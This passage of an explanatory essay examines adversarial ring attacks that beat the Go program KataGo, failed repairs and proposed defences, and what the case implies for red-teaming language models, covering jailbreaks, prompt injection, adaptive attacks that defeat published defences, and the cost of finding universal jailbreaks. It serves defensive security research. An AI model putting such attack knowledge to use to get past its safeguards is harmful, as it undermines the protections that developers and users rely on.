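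Wu had a similar experience with ordinary Go on the 9×9 board, where there are far fewer positions to cover. In the interview with Go Magic, he describes training a network for a few months only on that size, using a much wider variety of positions than usual, including many that KataGo had misjudged. The network became much better, but its evaluations of many side variations were still questionable. Correcting known errors evidently helps even when the network does not learn a reliable general rule.

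### Cheap to stop, expensive to find

In the abstract of the version published in 2025, Tseng and colleagues conclude that no defence they tested withstood adaptive attacks, meaning attacks developed or retrained against the defended program. Victims could, however, learn to resist a fixed adversary, which took 31 GPU-days on average, compared with 568 to train each new adversary. If a defender could somehow obtain a large and varied collection of attacks, training against all of them might be feasible.

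Tseng and colleagues draw from this the hopeful conclusion that a large enough collection might make a Go program fully secure. Nine closely related adversaries were not enough, and the experiment gives no estimate of how many would be. Defence takes little computing, but that helps only after somebody has done the computing needed to find the attack. The researchers supplied the computing for both sides and ran out of budget after nine rounds.

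### Proposed remedies

Tseng and colleagues suggest several approaches to try next. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of any of them against ring attacks in Go.

**Cheaper and more varied attacks.** The most direct approach is to find more attacks for the same money. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, which looks for situations where a trained program fails, without training an adversary. It uses quality-diversity search, which collects many different good solutions instead of improving a single best one. This would address Wu's complaint that an adversary stops exploring once it has a winning method. The search might find positions that no opponent could bring about in a real game. This matters less for defence, because KataGo can start its self-play from any legal position, but many of the corrections would then be for mistakes that no attacker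 could use. The search would also still need a reliable way to tell when KataGo had misjudged a position.

**Latent adversarial training** alters the numbers inside a network while it processes an ordinary input, choosing changes that push it towards a wrong answer, and trains it to answer correctly anyway. Unlike ordinary adversarial training, it doesn't need inputs that make the network fail, so it is meant to protect against failures for which nobody has an example. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) reports that the method made networks more robust to new kinds of attack in image and language tasks, but also that robustness training sometimes made networks more vulnerable to unfamiliar failures. Later work, such as *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025), has applied the method to how language models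 refuse harmful requests.

In Go, the method could use positions whose outcome is already known, so it would not need a ring attack for every training example. If KataGo's network can already recognise rings but other signals override this, training it to resist internal disturbances might help it use that ability. If the network has never learned to judge rings, disturbing its calculations in ordinary positions may not teach it how.

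**Populations of opponents.** Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) keep a growing collection of strategies for each player. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) describes the basic loop. Each pass measures how the collected strategies perform against one another, chooses a mixture of them for each player (typically an equilibrium), trains a new strategy to do as well as possible against the other player's mixture, and adds it to the collection.

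In rock-paper-scissors, if the collection starts with rock, the method first adds paper. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium between the two is to always play paper. The best reply to that is scissors, which the method adds next. Once the collection has all three, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, so the method does not keep cycling as plain self-play can.

Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds were already a step in this direction, because the victims kept old games in their training data. But each adversary trained against a single victim, and the victims never faced a deliberately chosen mixture of all the earlier adversaries. Full PSRO would correct this but would take considerable computing. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-Free PSRO*, report that the computing it needs significantly limits its practical use, and that most of the running time goes to playing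 out games. Playing out games also took a large part of the computing used to attack KataGo. Researchers still often develop PSRO on very small games. The experiments in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) include simplified poker and a version of liar's dice with one three-sided die per player. In Go, a single new strategy could take hundreds of GPU-days to train, and PSRO would still miss rings if that training failed to discover them.

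**Learning an equilibrium directly.** *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes DeepNash, a program trained solely to reach a Nash equilibrium in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. DeepNash won at least 97% of its games against each of eight existing programs. Stratego has a far larger game tree than Go, so the size of Go's tree alone need not rule out the approach. But KataGo had also looked safe because it beat existing opponents, and DeepNash's wins do not show how it would do against an adversary trained to find its weaknesses.

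The closest attempt in Go itself is QZero, which Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, trained for five months on seven graphics cards. It learns through self-play, and its training rewards some randomness in its choice of moves, which is meant to smooth its progress towards an equilibrium. It used no search in training or in the online games where it reached 5 dan. Liu and Wang write that it learns an equilibrium strategy, but also that training was far from finished, and a program that loses to stronger players is still exploitable. They report no tests against ring attacks. QZero has a convolutional network and trains against its own latest version, so there is little reason to expect it to judge rings better than KataGo did.

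All the attacks assume that the victim stays the same while the adversary trains. Tseng and colleagues suggest letting the deployed program update itself as its opponents learn. The KataGo-based bot that lost 14 of 15 games to Kellin Pelrine could then have trained on its first few defeats. The victim in round 4 needed only 8 GPU-days to adapt to a new adversary, or one day on eight V100 chips.

That victim could play as many games as it needed against a program, but a bot on a public server might have only a few game records from a human attacker. The bot would have to turn these into a wider set of practice positions, as KataGo's developers have done by hand. The defence also works only if the attacker has to practise against the live program. Anyone can download KataGo and train an adversary in private, so a server that learns from its losses would first encounter the attack after it was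 fully developed.

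## What the case implies for red-teaming

Red-teaming means deliberately searching for a system's failures before others encounter or exploit them. Hardly anyone had done this to KataGo before 2022, although many players had used it for more than three years without exploiting its mistakes about cyclic groups. The main lesson is that when experts use a system without searching for failures, the lack of reported problems is poor evidence that it has no serious weakness.

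When experts find no weakness, how strongly that suggests none exists depends on how likely they were to find one if it was there. Suppose a program is initially thought as likely to have an exploitable flaw as not. If testers with a 90% chance of finding such a flaw report nothing, the probability that it exists falls from 50% to about 9%. If users with only a 10% chance report nothing, it falls to about 47%. KataGo's users were probably closer to the 10% case, because large rings are rare and few people were looking for tricks.

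The lack of earlier reports of the exploit was still good evidence that ordinary players would not beat KataGo by accident. A single case cannot show how often a lack of reports is misleading. Researchers are more likely to publish an attack that works than one that fails, so people may have attacked other heavily used programs without success and never published the results.

The case also does not show whether strong players could have found the ring attack if someone had paid them to try. If they could have, companies should pay people to attack their systems; otherwise, only a machine search would have helped. Someone testing a new system cannot know in advance which is true, so it makes sense to use both people and machines.

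### A thousand ordinary games

Suppose a tester watches KataGo play 1,000 ordinary games and never sees it lose a won position through a huge blunder. If the chance of such a collapse is p in each game, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^1000, which equals 5% when p is about 0.003. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that KataGo collapses in at most about 0.3% of ordinary games.

The cyclic adversary won 973 of 1,000 games against the 2022 network at 4,096 visits. This is compatible with the tester's 0.3% limit, because that limit applies only to games that come about in the same way as those in the tester's sample, and the adversary creates a different kind of game.

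The limit can hold even on a server with active attackers. If one game in 1,000 is against someone who uses the ring attack and wins 97.3% of the time, KataGo collapses in about 0.1% of all games, and a sample of 1,000 games has about a 38% chance of containing no collapse. A million ordinary games without a collapse would lower the limit to 0.0003%, but the attacker would still win 97.3% of the time.

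Developers of language models use similar sampling to forecast everyday behaviour. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI had the new model rewrite the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations, and estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy. The estimate applies to ordinary users and puts no upper bound on what a determined attacker could achieve, which OpenAI tests separately.

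### A procedure drawn from the case

The Go studies suggest a way of testing that does not depend on anyone guessing the weakness beforehand:

1. Define failure by its outcome, not by the route to it. The researchers rewarded the adversary for winning, so it could discover rings without anyone having suggested them. A checklist of weaknesses that Go programmers had already published would have covered ladders and strange openings.
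2. Search against a frozen copy of the system. The cyclic adversary played about a million games against versions of KataGo that never adapted to it. It had time to learn a plan that looks hopeless until just before it succeeds.
3. Block the first finding and search again. The passing trick no longer worked once KataGo used 32 visits, which is well below superhuman strength. If the team had stopped there, it could reasonably have concluded that search protected KataGo.
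4. Have people interpret the attack and reproduce it. Kellin Pelrine turned a pile of strange game records into a plan that a person could follow. Pelrine's games against Leela Zero also suggested a more serious weakness there than the adversary's results had.
5. Test each repair with a newly trained attacker. KataGo's May 2023 network had learned to beat the original adversary, but a retrained one won nearly half its games at 4,096 visits.
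6. Report the attacker's compute. Any Go program will lose to a sufficiently stronger one, so a loss means little without its cost. The cyclic adversary needed at most 14% of the compute that had gone into its victim.

Some of these steps are harder than they sound. An attacker that learns from outcomes will also exploit mistakes in how the tester scores them, as the gift adversary did when it prolonged games to the 900-move limit. A few lines of code stopped KataGo from passing too early, but no equally simple rule stops it from building unsafe rings. Without changing the victim, a tester could count ring captures as losses for the adversary, as Tseng and colleagues did with games that reached the move limit. That should push the training towards other weaknesses, if it can find any.

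The fifth step also needs more than one new attacker. In the nine-round experiment, three of the defended networks looked fairly safe until a later adversary beat them all. A low win rate can result from a good defence or from an attacker that has stopped improving, so the tester should train several attackers from different starting points.

### Where Go differs

Go made the search for a weakness unusually easy. A computer can score the result of every game, whereas deciding whether a chatbot's answer is dangerous takes judgement. The adversary could replay as often as it liked without being banned for suspicious behaviour, and the program it attacked never learned from the games. An online service's operator, by contrast, can watch for attacks and change the system. OpenAI, for example, says in its GPT-5.6 card that it looks for unsafe patterns across conversations and repairs weaknesses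 that people report.

But other features of Go should have helped the defender. An attacker can only make legal moves, while someone attacking a language model can write almost anything. Making a Go program harder to beat also doesn't make it less useful. By contrast, OpenAI reports that its safeguards against computer attacks block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity with GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, as with earlier models. It says this extra blocking can inconvenience legitimate users.

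Attackers may find it harder to discover exploits in other systems than the researchers did in Go programs. The failure of several attempts to repair the Go programs is more worrying, because a chatbot's defenders have to deal with a far larger range of attacks.

Another objection is that people might be exploitable too. If an attacker could play a Go champion a million times, resetting the champion's memory after every game, the attacker might well learn to win with some peculiar trick. On this view, the attack shows what happens to any player who cannot learn, and it is unfair to compare KataGo with humans who can.

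Tseng and colleagues' standard of human-robustness, which KataGo does not meet, addresses much of this. A program that met the standard could still have weaknesses, but it would fail only where people would also fail, so replacing a person with it would not introduce new weaknesses.

The answer is incomplete because a champion might also have a blind spot that an amateur does not share, and nobody can run an experiment to find out. Tseng and colleagues compare the exploit with image recognition, where tiny changes to a picture can fool a program but probably not a person, though they note that researchers are still investigating how much such changes affect people. A clearer, practical difference is that anyone can download KataGo and practise attacks against an unchanging copy of it, which is impossible with a person.

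### People and machines as attackers

Most AI red-teaming now concerns language models. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to give help that its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in an email, web page or other material that the model reads while working for someone else.

Nobody gave Go experts a fixed task, time and a reward for breaking KataGo. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes an online contest that offered similar conditions for attacking language models. More than 500 people took part, and the first prize was $8,000. The researchers also ran an automated search on 29 of the same prompt-injection scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%.

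This is the best evidence that people can outperform automated search, but the two sides were unequal. Up to several hundred people tried each scenario, while the search had only one run, even though its results vary a lot from run to run. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, and the other two did worse than the search. The contest therefore shows the value of a large and varied group more clearly than the value of an individual expert.

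An earlier study reached the opposite conclusion. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts on 30 security challenges run by Dreadnode, their own AI security company. Users who automated at least part of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. But on some challenges that required creativity, people who succeeded by hand were about five times as fast.

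These users chose their own methods, so the ones who wrote programs may simply have been more skilled. The researchers also counted very large numbers of requests as a sign of automation, so their automated group probably included the most persistent users. More than half of the automated cases also involved manual work. The study shows that automation is correlated with success, but it does not compare people with a machine working alone.

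Automated attackers got stronger results once companies trained them for the task. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that the company trained by reinforcement learning to attack its web-browsing agent. The attacker found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports. This is the closest parallel to the ring attack, although OpenAI's attacker could read its target's private reasoning, an advantage the Go adversary did not have.

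OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports a much larger difference. The company trained an attacker against a varied group of defending models that were trained at the same time, using about as much compute as some of its largest post-training runs. In a re-creation of an earlier prompt-injection contest, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, while human testers succeeded in 13%. OpenAI ran the comparison itself, and GPT-Red and the human testers did not have equal resources.

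The difference from Nasr and colleagues' result is probably due in large part to the kind of search. Their program used a language model to generate variations and kept the promising ones, with at most 800 queries per scenario and no training. In Go too, simple scripted attackers had almost no success against the patched KataGo, while a trained adversary beat it nearly every time. A failed automated search is weak evidence of safety if it used little computation.

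Nasr and colleagues also offer a historical reason why people had been ahead. Simple algorithms had long been better than people at finding changes to images that fool a classifier, but the same approach worked less well on language, where small changes in wording have unpredictable effects. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, a 2025 study, adds that people often overlook effective inputs that look unnatural, while automated methods miss some strategies that people discovered and that work on many models.

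By late 2026, trained machine attackers have the largest reported advantage, at least for prompt injection, but people are still finding serious weaknesses. In an account of its collaboration with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, OpenAI reported that AISI tested OpenAI's monitoring systems and found universal jailbreaks, methods that work on many different harmful requests, both by hand and with automated methods.

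### Whether defences hold

Nasr and colleagues also attacked 12 published defences, most of whose developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One defence used a model trained on examples of prompt injections and let through only 2% of a fixed set of attacks. An adaptive search raised the attack success rate to 96%. This is very similar to what happened with KataGo, which learned to beat the original adversary but lost to retrained ones.

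The newest models resist attacks better, but adaptive attacks still work better than fixed ones. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with 7,826 harmful requests and four families of automated attack. Both models withstood most attempts. Fixed ways of disguising a request hardly worked any more, and most of the successful attacks adjusted to the model's replies.

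GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. But OpenAI trained the model on GPT-Red's attacks, so this is like testing KataGo against an adversary it had already trained against. The test is harder than one with a fixed list of attacks, because GPT-Red revises its attacks as it sees the target's replies. Even so, the Go results are a reason to train a new attacker against the finished model before drawing conclusions. OpenAI reports that it tested a later model, GPT-6 Astra, on old jailbreaks and in new rounds with its latest automated attackers.

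According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI wrote in its card for GPT-5.6 that outside testers at AISI had also found universal jailbreaks for computer attacks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed those jailbreaks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. The Decoder reported that AISI had also found a universal jailbreak for the previous model, GPT-5.5.

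Testers usually find some attack, so they have begun to report how much finding it costs. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from FAR.AI, the research group behind the Go studies, compares four models by the estimated price of finding a universal jailbreak with the group's own tools. In the first results, from July 2026, the estimate was less than $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The group found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. It calls this result "not a certificate of safety", because it tested only certain attacks. For some models, an expert attacker found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

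Nasr and colleagues take a stricter view. They argue that testers should assume an attacker with a large budget and ask whether a defence breaks at all. They would not call a defence secure if it fell after a day's work on a cluster of graphics chips. That standard is reasonable for someone guarding against well-funded attackers. But in Go, an attacker with unlimited compute could always train a stronger program, so a good defence differs from a weak one only in how much compute it takes to beat. Measuring the resources an attack needs is also useful for chatbots, provided that nobody assumes the least demanding attack found so far is the least demanding one possible.

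A report that nobody found an attack needs the same care. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. How much this lowers the chance that one exists depends on how likely Anthropic's search was to find it. Such a statement is more informative when it includes the number of testers, their time and access, and the compute they used. OpenAI gives some of this information for GPT-5.6, reporting that it spent more than 700,000 A100 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks.

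### Does capability bring robustness?

One reading of the Go case is that making a system more capable does not make it robust. KataGo was far better than any human in ordinary play and still lost to a novice-level program. AISI's tests of language models support this reading. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) reported that capability test scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks, and that AISI had broken every system it tested.

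The other reading is that Go programs are an unusual case. Their developers wanted them to play well and had no reason to protect them from attackers, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such programs may be unusually vulnerable. AISI's results give this reading some support. Davies reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to seven hours within six months, and attributed such gains to engineering work on safeguards, not to greater intelligence. UKTN (2025) reported the same roughly 40-fold increase from UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which also found that every system was still vulnerable.

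The readings conflict less than they seem to. The best models needed a lot of separate work to resist attacks, which suggests that capability alone does not make systems safe. There is weaker evidence that the Go programs' weakness came from more than neglect. The nine rounds of retraining left many kinds of ring uncovered, but they were a small effort by current standards. The adversaries in that experiment took 5,114 V100 GPU-days to train, while OpenAI's search for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 took about 29,000 GPU-days on faster chips.

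A better test would use a Go program whose developers made security a main aim from the start and spent as much on finding attacks as AI companies now do. If new adversaries still beat it with little effort, neglect of security would no longer be a good explanation for the weakness. Otherwise, the ring attack would look more like the result of training a program only to win ordinary games.
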